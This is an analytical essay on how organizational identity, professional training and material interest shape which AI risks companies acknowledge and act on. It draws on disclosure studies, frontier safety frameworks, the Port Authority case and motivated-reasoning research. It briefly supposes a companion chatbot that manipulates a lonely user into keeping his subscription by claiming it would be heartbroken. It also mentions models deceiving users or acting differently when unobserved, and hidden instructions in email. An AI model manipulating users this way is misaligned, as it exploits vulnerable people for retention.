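# How institutional identity shapes which AI risks organizations take seriously

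## What organizational identity means and what it is said to do

Organizational identity is what members of an organization agree is central, distinctive and lasting about it. Management scholars have used the idea since the 1980s to explain why organizations react as they do to threats and change. In artificial intelligence (AI), it offers one explanation for why organizations put a great deal of effort into addressing some dangers and very little into others. The evidence for each danger does not seem to account for the difference.

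Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, measured part of that pattern. They collected 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies (the top 100, plus a random hundred from the next 900) and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. They then compared the results with 272 experts' judgements of how severe each risk is. Among the top 100 they found no correlation (coefficient −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28). Of the five risks that the experts rated most severe, 35 of the top 100 companies named weapons and cyberattacks, 16 named false information and four named dangerous capabilities. None named the race between developers or the concentration of power. A company may manage a risk without mentioning it, and the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares at the time. Still, something besides severity must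 shape what companies talk about. Identity is one candidate, and money, law and expertise are others.

### Identity and its neighbours

Stuart Albert and David Whetten proposed the three-part definition in 1985. As Yamashiro (2015) points out in *Conceptual Expansion into Organizational Identity Change*, their account allows an organization to have several identities, to share traits with other organizations, and to change over time while keeping some continuity. People often read the definition more strictly, as saying that an organization has a single identity that is unique and never changes. *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability* (Gioia, Schultz and Corley, 2000) goes further than Albert and Whetten, arguing that identity and outsiders' opinions keep reshaping each other and that this fluidity helps organizations adapt. If this is right, identity is hard to use as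 a cause, because an identity that shifts with each year's press coverage cannot explain why an organization neglects a risk for ten years.

One member's answer may also differ from the shared one, because organizations socialize people imperfectly. Dutton, Dukerich and Harquail (1994) make this point in *Organizational Images and Member Identification* and add that members differ in how strongly they define themselves by the traits they see in their employer. Members who strongly define themselves this way take threats to the organization personally. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, angry customers sent oil-soaked, cut-up credit cards to Exxon's card centre, and newspapers reported that employees who worked far from any tanker were questioning their faith in the firm.

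Several other things can be mistaken for identity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is a convenient example because it has written about itself at length.

Anthropic calls itself "safety-first" in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. That would be an organizational identity if most of its staff, asked separately, described the company that way and meant it. The published phrase is weaker evidence because it shows only how the leadership would like staff to describe the company. Leaders commonly make such claims to create a shared identity, as Dutton and colleagues observe. The claims can influence members whether or not they are accurate.

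A mission narrative is the story an organization tells about why it exists and why its work does good. Anthropic tells its story in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave. The company believes AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway, as a "calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. An employee could agree that the company puts safety first and still doubt that this bet is right.

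Image is what outsiders think of an organization, so Hatch and Schultz (2002), in *The dynamics of organizational identity*, distinguish it from identity, though they allow that members partly see themselves in that image. Anthropic has no single image, as reactions to its S-1 show. In October 2026 it filed this registration statement, which a company must submit before first selling shares to the American public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, thought the risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest by any company going public, since they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected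 that the filing contained little for anyone but investors.

Hatch and Schultz define culture as the tacit assumptions, beliefs and values through which members make sense of things, whereas members can usually put their organization's identity into words. At an AI company, culture would show in whether colleagues help or get impatient with an engineer who holds up a launch over one odd test result. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), culture affects which safety actions are available, intelligible and legitimate, but people still have to take them. Safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits by which an organization recognizes and handles danger, has its own theory.

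Professional identity is a person's idea of what a member of their occupation is, knows and is responsible for. People keep it when they change employers, so a security engineer who moves from a bank to Anthropic will probably go on looking for attackers.

Material interest, finally, is what an organization stands to gain or lose in money, power or legal liability. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the company has strong reasons to keep selling. But according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation and must by law balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.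 Purpose and profit are hard to separate in practice. Right after calling itself safety-first, Anthropic adds that "the market agrees". If safety helps a company sell its products, a safety measure alone doesn't show whether identity or money produced it.

### Five kinds of AI risk

Whether a warning suits an organization's idea of itself depends partly on what kind of danger it concerns.

- Misuse: someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for example to write malware or run a scam.
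- Loss of control: AI systems act against their developers' intentions, and nobody can reliably stop or correct them.
- Accidents in use: a system fails while people are using it for its proper purpose, as when a hospital's skin-cancer model is less accurate on darker skin.
- Harm to users: the product hurts the person using it even without a breakdown, for instance by fostering emotional dependence.
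- Concentration of power: those who own or control advanced AI gain wealth and power at the expense of everyone else.

The sorting is rough and leaves out job losses and environmental damage, but it shows who is at fault. In misuse the culprit is usually an outsider, while in concentration of power the developer itself may be the danger. Saeri and colleagues found that, of the 100 largest companies, 29 named fraud and scams, 18 named unreliable performance, six named overreliance and unsafe use, two named misalignment (their nearest category to loss of control) and none named concentration of power.

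Developers of the most capable AI models have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the severe risks they test for and what they will do if a model reaches a danger level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. A complete framework, in their view, explains how the company finds risks, how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it will use, and who decides and who checks. Its central rule is that if tests show a model has reached a given level of risk, safeguards of a given strength must be in place. If the company cannot achieve them, it should pause development or release.

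Frameworks now have some legal force. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to submit one. California requires large developers to publish theirs and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own rules. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, borrowed largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. Companies mostly listed dangers chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. A danger that nobody thought of while drafting the framework therefore gets no threshold. This is one place where an organization's idea of itself could affect which risks it addresses without anyone noticing.

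### A scale of seriousness

An organization takes a risk seriously when it tests for the risk, assigns staff and money to it, and can stop or change a decision because of it. The scale below has five steps.

| Step | What happens inside | What outsiders can look at |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Someone in the organization sees the danger | Whistleblowers' accounts, court exhibits, interviews, audits |
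| Named | The organization acknowledges it in its own words | Annual reports, stock-market filings, published policies |
| Measured | Staff test for it against a threshold | Test results, thresholds in safety frameworks |
| Staffed | People with time, money and authority work on it | Named officers, team sizes, budgets |
| Able to stop a decision | A finding can delay, change or cancel a plan | Written veto rights, postponed launches, contracts given up |

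Noticing a risk is the step that outsiders find hardest to observe. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that the people who observe a risk often work several levels below senior management, and a poor culture can lead leaders to underestimate what those people have seen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors check both that a company has policies and whether it actively looks for hidden faults before they cause incidents.

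Naming a risk takes little effort and is easy to observe. Saeri and colleagues counted any public statement that recognized a risk, even one that described no response, and they warn that a company may make such statements for show. They also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some safeguards but rarely linked them to a particular risk. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a named risk reached the third step.

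The frameworks provide more evidence about the upper steps, and it is mostly unfavorable. Stelling and colleagues report that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that many relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic described a similar post in detail. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when discussing a pause in development and did not make clear who would make the final decision.

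Formal powers can also mislead. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz concludes from the share structure that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

An organization's conduct is better evidence than its wording. Anthropic, for example, lost a customer over a danger it had named. Nolan reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had rejected a condition that its models be available for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

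An organization does not have to take the steps in order. A law can require a company to measure a risk that few of its staff believe in, and a company can assign people to work on a risk that it never names.

### Four premises

The identity explanation makes four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. Members of an organization share an identity.
2. That identity affects which warnings get attention and resources.
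3. Organizations discount warnings that contradict their identity more than equally strong warnings that fit it. To discount a warning is to give it less response than an equally strong warning of another kind would get.
4. They do this over and above anything that money, law and expertise would lead them to do.

Premise 1 would fail if employees of one company, questioned separately, disagreed about what the company is as much as people from different companies do. It would also be doubtful if their answers changed whenever the business strategy did. But a survey in quiet times could miss a real identity. Dutton and colleagues note that members often do not notice their organization's distinctive traits until something challenges those traits.

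Researchers on identity tend to treat premise 2 as established. *Rekindling the Flame*, an article about a community that revived its standing as a track-and-field town, states in passing that identity influences how members interpret strategic issues and respond to threats. It cites, among other works, a 1991 study of how the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey dealt with homelessness in its facilities. It would count against the premise if two organizations with plainly different identities received the same warning and gave it the same staff and budget, or if an organization redefined itself without changing its spending on each risk.

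The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is also the hardest to test. Testing it requires pairs of equally strong warnings, and researchers have to decide in advance which warning in each pair contradicts the organization's identity. Otherwise they could label any neglected warning a contradiction afterwards. For Anthropic, the warning that criminals could use its models fits the mission narrative, because it gives careful developers a reason to lead the field. The warning that Anthropic's own presence at the frontier speeds up the race undermines the calculated bet. If Anthropic responded to the second warning as much as to the first, or more, the premise would fail.

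Members may ignore a warning that conflicts with their organization's identity, but the conflict can also make them pay more attention to it. Dutton and colleagues argue that actions that clash with an identity interrupt routine and prompt members to ask what the organization is really about.

Anthropic's S-1 offers mixed evidence on this point. In passages that Nolan quotes, the company warns that misaligned models could undermine its own safety research, which is an uncomfortable admission for a safety-first company. But the subject of the sentence about concentration of power is "AI deployed at scale", not Anthropic. Companies write risk disclosures partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither passage reveals much about which warnings are taken seriously inside the company.

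There are other good explanations besides premise 4. When companies can choose which risks to report, they tend to report those that affect their own finances and neglect those that fall on the public, and Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with this. A company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each additional point of vulnerability, on a five-point scale, that experts assigned to its sector. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 11 named discrimination and two named misalignment. Identity could explain that gap, since misalignment means that a developer's own product no longer serves its maker's purposes, but so could liability, since people can already sue over discrimination.

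Other rival explanations concern ordinary working conditions. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed oppressive hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative among the reasons people keep quiet about safety. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, said that rewarding workers for accident-free records can teach them not to report accidents. Either could keep workers from raising a warning, whatever the organization's identity.

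The premise would be wrong if companies with the same financial exposure, legal duties and technical staff, but different identities, treated the same risks alike. The strongest evidence for it would be organizations acting on their identity even when doing so hurts their business. Anthropic's refusal of the government's terms looks like such a case. The refusal may have been meant to protect a brand that customers pay for, though the company warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Even if Anthropic was acting on its identity, the refusal supports only part of the explanation. It suggests that identity can outweigh money when a danger fits the company's view of itself, but it doesn't show how Anthropic treats warnings that this view is wrong.

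## How identity affects the reading of a warning

Warnings go unanswered for different reasons. Sometimes nobody was in a position to notice the danger, and sometimes people noticed it and decided that it was somebody else's job. An organization's identity could affect the outcome at five stages:

1. Who is looking, and where.
2. Whether the matter counts as "our kind of problem".
3. Whether anyone can measure it.
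4. Which remedies seem proper.
5. Whether accepting the warning would hurt members' view of themselves.

At the first stage, an organization can fail by not seeing the danger. At later stages, somebody has seen it, and the organization fails by dismissing it or choosing a poor response. Measurement falls in between, since people who cannot measure a danger may suspect it without being able to show that it exists. A company that has not seen a danger may need different staff or need to look in different places. If its managers have seen the danger and dismissed it, more information probably won't help. Dismissal also tends to leave evidence, such as a memo or a refused budget request, whereas a failure to see leaves almost none. Researchers therefore know more about dismissals and may overestimate how common they are.

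### Homeless people at the Port Authority

One warning that went through all five stages concerned homeless people in New York. In *Keeping an Eye on the Mirror* (1991), which later writers on identity often cite, Jane Dutton and Janet Dukerich studied how the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey dealt with homeless people in its buildings. The Port Authority, founded in 1921, runs transport facilities for the two states. In the 1980s it ran three airports, a large bus terminal in Manhattan, and several bridges and tunnels, and it also owned the World Trade Center. Dutton and Dukerich interviewed 25 employees, read internal reports, memos and speeches, and collected press coverage. They used recurring themes to work out what employees thought the Port Authority was, and how employees had understood homelessness at each point between 1982 and 1989.

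Employees most often described their organization as a professional body with technical expertise, and said it was not a social service agency. They also called it ethical, committed to the region and good at providing transport. Some called it a "can-do" organization that fixed things, or a family that deserved their loyalty.

In 1982 the number of homeless people at the bus terminal rose. Manhattan property was becoming more valuable, and hundreds of men had lost their rooms as owners closed cheap single-room hotels. The Port Authority had just enlarged and refurbished the terminal, which made the homeless people there more noticeable. It had a large police force, and managers treated the matter as police business. Officers used an anti-loitering law to evict people.

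By 1985 homeless people were also living in the airports and the World Trade Center, and facility managers had to set aside money for the problem. Managers at the bus terminal still wanted to get homeless people out of the building, and they started looking for social service agencies that would take them in.

In 1987, New York City repealed its anti-loitering law, crack cocaine pushed up the number of homeless people, and the police union, which was in a contract dispute, fed the newspapers unflattering stories about the Port Authority. Members of the public complained that the Port Authority was evicting people inhumanely. Management set up a central Homeless Project Team and paid for research, and managers began to describe homelessness as a business problem with a moral side.

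In 1988 the Port Authority's leaders argued in public that homelessness was a problem for the whole region, and they paid for two drop-in centres. They had expected the municipal authorities to run the centres, but those authorities balked. Port Authority staff resigned themselves to doing the work and later began to feel heroic about it. By 1989 they saw their organization as a "quiet advocate" for the homeless. In the 1990s it was spending about $3 million a year on eight outreach teams and training its police to work with social service agencies.

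Identity probably had little effect at the first stage, because nobody could miss people sleeping in a newly refurbished terminal. It is a much better explanation for the choice of remedy. People who thought of themselves as engineers and transport managers did not want to run shelters, and they looked for someone else to do it. Dutton and Dukerich also argue that bad publicity pushed the organization to act because it contradicted employees' view of the organization as ethical and first-class.

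The Port Authority's identity had about half a dozen parts, and they supported different responses. "We are not social workers" explains the evictions, while "we fix things for the region" explains the drop-in centres. A researcher could therefore explain almost any response after the event. The study also had no comparison organization. Other transit systems, in New York and elsewhere, set up programmes for homeless people too, which suggests that the situation was pushing all of them towards similar responses. The evictions also depended on a law, and when the city repealed it, managers would have needed a new policy whatever they thought the Port Authority was.

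The Port Authority's response also changed its identity. Jacobs, Christe-Zeyse and colleagues (2008) contrast an organization's formal claims about itself, which seldom change, with members' interpretations of those claims, which, according to one school of thought, members renegotiate from time to time. This contrast fits the Port Authority well, which remained a transport body while its staff changed their minds about what a good one does. Anyone testing whether identity causes a response therefore needs to measure the identity first. A researcher who surveyed the staff in 1989 would have found an organization that cared about the homeless, and might have concluded that this was why it had helped them.

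### Who is looking

Most dangers are harder to notice than a crowd in a bus terminal, and identity might filter which ones an organization sees. The best-known evidence comes from a study of one company. *Technology, Identity, and Inertia Through the Lens of “The Digital Photography Company”* (2009), by Mary Tripsas of Harvard Business School, follows a start-up for ten years, until a much larger competitor bought it. The company sold to digital photographers and thought of itself as a digital photography company. It nearly missed the chance to move into the broader market for digital storage, according to *The Role of Identity in Organizational Evolution* in the magazine strategy+business.

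Tripsas calls a technology "identity-challenging" when it departs from what people expect of an organization, given its identity. She gives two reasons why companies struggle with such technologies. First, members notice and interpret events in ways that suit the identity, so they may overlook the opportunity. Second, even when they see it and try to change the company's identity, the old one is tied to routines and to beliefs inside and outside the company. Customers, suppliers and financial analysts have their own ideas of what the company is, so they also have to accept a change of direction.

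Missing a market differs from missing a danger. Nobody at a photography company has to feel guilty about overlooking storage, so the case may understate how hard it is to take in a warning that accuses. It may also overstate the difficulty, because an opportunity is easy to ignore when nothing bad happens straight away, whereas a danger may force itself on people's attention. The larger problem is that Tripsas counts so much as identity. *Shifting Identity* (2009), a blog post on an earlier draft, quotes her as writing that a company's routines, "information filters, capabilities, knowledge base, and beliefs" all reflect its identity. If capabilities reflect identity, it is hard to tell whether the company overlooked storage because of what it thought it was or because its engineers and salespeople knew about cameras.

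Comparing firms with similar capabilities could help separate the effect of identity from that of capability. *Why Do Incumbents Respond Heterogeneously to Disruptive Innovations?* raises this possibility. Established firms in one industry are often very similar but still respond differently to the same innovation. Perhaps decision makers in some firms think the innovation strengthens their firm's identity, while those in others see it as a threat. This comparison is a better design than a single case because the firms' knowledge and markets are roughly the same.

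Which AI risks people notice depends partly on where they come from, and occupation has a similar effect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on practitioners, describes one comparison in which Chinese practitioners were optimistic that big data and AI could narrow income gaps between regions, while other practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality. The review also finds that only 43% of the papers reported participants' gender and race, and many of those noted that white, Western men were overrepresented. So an AI company could overlook a danger because of whom it hires, even if its staff have no shared idea of the company.

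### "Our kind of problem"

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argue that which dangers people worry about depends on how their group is organized. They reason that there are more dangers than anyone can keep in mind, and experts disagree about many of them, so the evidence cannot settle which ones people should worry about. People therefore have to select, and in Douglas and Wildavsky's account each kind of group tends to pick dangers that let it blame its usual opponents and justify its own way of doing things.

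Douglas and Wildavsky argue that hierarchies worry about disorder and rule-breaking, while people who live by markets worry about whatever would interfere with trade. A voluntary group of equals cannot order its members to stay. It tends to dwell on hidden and irreversible harms caused by large institutions, because seeing the outside world as wicked gives members a reason to remain. For this last type, Douglas and Wildavsky had American environmental groups in mind.

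John Adams's handbook chapter on the book (2016) gives an example of this from a scientific disagreement. Some researchers think that certain substances that are poisonous in high doses may do good in low ones. Committed environmentalists tend to regard the idea as part of a conspiracy by the chemical and nuclear industries to protect their profits, and they judge the research by who they believe is behind it.

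The theory is attractive for studying AI risk because it explains both which dangers organizations pick and how much they worry. A company that prides itself on building things carefully, for example, would readily worry about careless competitors. But showing that a belief helps a group survive does not explain how its members came to hold it, without also showing how groups acquire the beliefs that help them.

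The theory did poorly when researchers tested it on individuals. Around 1990 Karl Dake, who worked with Wildavsky, wrote questionnaires that measured how far a person leaned towards each way of life. In later surveys, the scores together explained only about 5% of the variation in how risky people thought things were, or 7% after a correction for unreliable questions. With 5% explained, knowing a stranger's scores would reduce the typical error in guessing their rating of nuclear power by only about 2.5%.

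Defenders can reply that Douglas and Wildavsky were writing about institutions, and that a questionnaire filled in at home removes the institution. The same person may worry about different things as a union member and as a parent. This is a fair objection to the surveys, but it leaves the theory with little support. *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999), a review of two decades of this work, concludes that cultural theory is still useful for understanding how groups interpret danger and come to trust or distrust the institutions that manage it, but that its role needs rethinking. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, keeps the idea that worldviews drive perceptions of risk, but he measures worldviews differently and pays more attention to the psychology that connects the two. He argues that if his version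 fits people's actual perceptions better, that is a reason to prefer it, even over versions closer to the original theory.

Large companies' disclosures, though only a rough check, suggest that being responsible for a danger doesn't lead an organization to see it as "ours". Saeri and colleagues found that companies were no more likely to acknowledge an AI risk when experts thought their role in developing or using AI made them most responsible for addressing it. The vulnerability of their own sector mattered more, which could reflect self-interest as much as identity. Even in sectors that experts rated "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, most companies didn't mention it.

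### Measurement and remedies

Organizations can easily put off dealing with a danger they haven't measured. At the Port Authority, the research came in 1987, along with a dedicated team, five years after the police had started evicting people. Before that, managers had little except complaints to show how large the problem was.

An organization's identity could affect which measurements it considers worth paying for. But some things are hard to measure even for people who want to. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners whose jobs already included measuring how language models demean or stereotype social groups. Many tools were publicly available, but they often didn't suit the systems the practitioners worked on. So if a company with such staff reports few numbers on stereotyping, that is only weak evidence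 that the company doesn't care about it.

Outsiders can also force organizations to measure a danger. Saeri and colleagues report that after the United Kingdom required listed companies to disclose greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, the companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. Presumably very few of them changed how they saw themselves. The requirement was enough to change their conduct, so when an organization hasn't measured a danger, the lack of a requirement is a simpler explanation than its identity.

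The next stage is the choice of remedy, and people often understand a problem through the remedy they have at hand. The Port Authority had police officers, so it saw homelessness as loitering. Lynn Eden, drawing on the American military, uses the term "organizational frame" for a settled way of deciding what counts as a problem and a solution. An AI company might do the same as the Port Authority with users who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Its engineers can train a second model to detect such conversations, and that feels like proper work for an engineering company. Making the product less engaging might work better, but nobody considers that engineering, and it costs money.

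Identity may explain less here than it seems to. A manager who has a police force may be acting sensibly by using it, whatever the manager thinks the organization is. The Port Authority's later years are stronger evidence for identity, because the organization had money for shelters and still tried to have someone else run them, so a lack of money can't explain its objection to running them itself.

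### Warnings that hurt

Some warnings are unwelcome because they reflect badly on the people who receive them. Kimberly Elsbach and Roderick Kramer studied a mild example in 1996, the reactions of staff and students at leading American business schools to rankings in *Business Week*. Many felt that the rankings ignored what was best about their school, or contradicted its claims about its standing. They had read the rankings closely, but they found ways to dismiss them, by pointing to other qualities or by comparing their school with a different set of rivals.

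Kahan and other psychologists use the term identity-protective cognition for the general process in which people assess evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group they care about. The best-known experiment, reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017), tested two possible explanations for why Americans go on disagreeing about risks when good evidence is easy to find. They may lack the skill to understand the evidence, or group loyalties may interfere with the skill they have.

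The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, meaning the ability to reason with numbers, and then showed each of them a table of invented results. In one version the table concerned a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Reading the table correctly means comparing rates. About 75% of patients who used the cream improved, against 84% of those who did not, so patients did better without it. The cream can look effective because the largest number in the table is 223, the count of patients who used it and improved. Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table showing whether crime rose or fell in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column headings for half of the participants, so the ban appeared to work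 in some tables and fail in others.

On the skin cream question, people with higher numeracy did better. On the gun ban question, people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their political side, with a margin of error of 10 points. For people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points, with a margin of 14. The highly numerate participants seemed to accept the tempting wrong answer when they liked it and to work out the rates when they did not.

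The experiment produced two findings, which have not held up equally well. People interpret evidence more accurately when it favours their side, and skill with numbers widens that gap. The second finding made the experiment famous and is more alarming for organizations, since it would mean that a company's best analysts are the most able to explain away an unwelcome result. It was also less certain from the start. The gap was 20 points wider among people with more numerical skill, with a margin of error of about 17 points if the figures are treated as independent.

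Later researchers have mostly failed to find that numeracy makes motivated reasoning worse. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), by Ballarini and Sloman, followed Kahan's approach and found motivated reasoning in general, but not this effect. In an email exchange reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that their sample differed from his in size and in its spread of numeracy and political views. He added that it was misleading to speak of a failed replication when the designs differed. He had a point, because a small sample can easily miss an effect of this kind.

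That defence has since become harder to make. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, changed the topic to migration and tested ways to encourage more active reasoning. Another team, in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), fixed its analysis before collecting data. Neither study found the effect. Glüer and Spectre's *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists both among the null results, along with a 2023 study that took complaints about earlier replications into account and still did not find the effect. Glüer and Spectre describe the science as "hardly settled", which seems generous to the original result.

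They also doubt that the effect, if it exists, would be evidence of motivated reasoning. Suppose someone has read a good deal about gun laws and believes that bans reduce crime. A table that suggests the opposite would surprise them, and it is reasonable to check a surprising result more carefully. They would produce the same pattern of answers without trying to protect a belief or an identity. Similarly, an engineer at an organization who has watched a system run safely for three years has some reason to doubt an alarm, and outsiders would find it hard to tell that doubt from wounded pride.

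### From individuals to organizations

Even a solid finding about individuals would not transfer directly to a company. The participants in these experiments had nothing to lose by misreading a table, whereas an employee who misreads a test result may cause an accident and lose their job. That should make employees more careful. But an employee who accepts an unwelcome result may also annoy colleagues and put a bonus at risk, pressures that the experiments did not include. Political loyalty is also a poor stand-in for attachment to an employer, because people usually hold their politics for decades, while most change jobs several times.

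The effect of individual biases on an organization depends on how it passes warnings along. Suppose a warning must go through five managers in turn, and each forwards it 90% of the time if it fits the company's view of itself and 80% of the time if it doesn't. A warning that fits reaches the top 59% of the time, and one that doesn't fit reaches it 33% of the time, so a small bias in each manager produces a large one in the company. If instead any of the five can take a warning straight to the top, and they decide independently, both kinds get through more than 99.9% of the time and the same bias hardly matters. Two companies whose employees are equally defensive could therefore treat the same danger very differently.

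It is doubtful that the readers in that second case are independent. Companies hire people who like what the company does and promote those who fit in, so colleagues may well have the same blind spots. A fifth reader adds little if the first four missed something for a reason all five share.

An organization can also neglect a danger when none of its members is biased. If police officers are the only staff who meet the public at a bus terminal, reports about the homeless will come from the police, however open-minded the officers are. The failed replications therefore weaken the identity explanation less than they might seem to. The better evidence for it was always the conduct of whole organizations, such as the Port Authority, though it is unclear how much of the Port Authority's conduct the law, the newspapers and the number of people sleeping in the terminal would have produced regardless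 of its identity.

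## How professions differ over what counts as an AI risk

Several occupations in a hospital face the same hazard, so researchers can compare them, which the Port Authority study didn't allow. In 1986 the anthropologist Steve Rayner published a study of how hospital staff managed radiation. Using Mary Douglas's theory of risk, he found that occupational groups within one institution differed over how to judge the hazard and how to handle it. A given dose does the same damage to a surgeon as to a radiographer, so the disagreement probably had more to do with the occupations than with the radiation.

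Differences in training may explain why professions disagree about risk. Orthopaedic surgeons in Britain request X-rays during operations, stand close to the machine, and share responsibility with radiographers for keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable. Radiographers train intensively in radiation safety, but surgeons are not required to take a course in it. Rayner, however, in a later passage quoted by Tansey and O'Riordan, agreed with Douglas that the organization of the group matters most. On this view, a surgeon who gives orders and a porter who takes them might disagree about radiation even if they had taken the same safety course. Rank, exposure and legal responsibility also vary with occupation, and their effects are hard to separate from those of training.

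Professions can also differ over what the word "risk" means. Tansey and O'Riordan contrast two definitions. In the technical one, risk is the probability of exposure multiplied by the size of the harm. In Rayner's, it also depends on trust, consent and liability. People trained in the technical definition ask how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, but those estimates don't answer the questions someone trained in Rayner's would ask about who agreed to the danger and who would be liable for the harm.

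### One chatbot, five specialists

Suppose a company plans to sell a companion chatbot to lonely people. The chatbot remembers what they say and can read their email and buy things for them. If five specialists from different professions examined it before launch, their training would probably lead them to look for different risks first.

| Specialist | Tests first | Finds convincing | Tends to omit |
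|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | How often the chatbot carries out a request correctly | Average scores on a large set of tasks | Rare failures, and harm from a product that works |
| Alignment researcher, who studies whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intended | Whether it deceives users, or behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved | Determined attempts to provoke bad behaviour | Worse service for some groups |
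| AI ethics researcher | Whether it treats some groups worse, and whether users agreed to its use of their messages | Comparisons between groups, interviews with people affected | Abilities that later versions might have |
| Security engineer | Whether an outsider can take control, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the chatbot reads | A working attack | Harm without an attacker |
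| Clinician | How it responds to a user who mentions suicide | Following users over time, ideally with a comparison group | What the chatbot can do with its tools |

Suppose a user tries to cancel his chatbot subscription, the chatbot tells him it will be heartbroken, and he stays. The engineer may see only that customer retention has improved, and the security engineer finds no intrusion. The clinician thinks the man is becoming dependent, the alignment researcher suspects that the model has learned to manipulate people, and the ethics researcher objects to a company making money from loneliness. These last three would also recommend different remedies, and retraining the model would satisfy only the alignment researcher.

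Professions overlap in the AI risks they study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted thousands of research papers by the risks they address. They listed emotional over-reliance on AI as an ethics topic and sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, as a safety topic. The two can occur together, as when a chatbot flatters a man until he prefers it to his friends. They also found ethics researchers working on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its rules), though safety researchers have studied it much more.

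Professions also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most machine-learning research, but an alignment researcher has to worry about the other 0.1%. At that rate, a companion chatbot that has a million conversations a day fails in a thousand of them. Those failures are tolerable if it recommends a dull film, but not if it encourages someone to stop taking their medication.

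Aviation engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie doesn't think alignment researchers can adopt a figure like that, because they have no long accident record to calculate it from and a model might hide its faults during testing. He argues instead that they should require stronger evidence when the possible harm is more severe and harder to reverse.

Alignment researchers may not meet the standard of evidence they profess. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its main claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine discussed their limitations seriously. One person coded all ten papers, so the results are rough, but the upper end of the margin of error for the share of papers with independent checks is still only 28%.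 A profession's standard of evidence is therefore not a reliable guide to the evidence its members produce.

### What AI researchers worry about

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest evidence on researchers' worries, from a University College London survey conducted in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4% of those invited. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organizations.

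In the survey, 3,718 people answered the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of these, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% the effect on jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe such as human extinction.

That last figure depends partly on how the team sorted the answers. It counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, and "disempowerment" at 1.0%. Together, the three categories account for at most 8.4%, because one answer could fall into more than one category. Loss of control, broadly defined, could therefore be almost level with misinformation.

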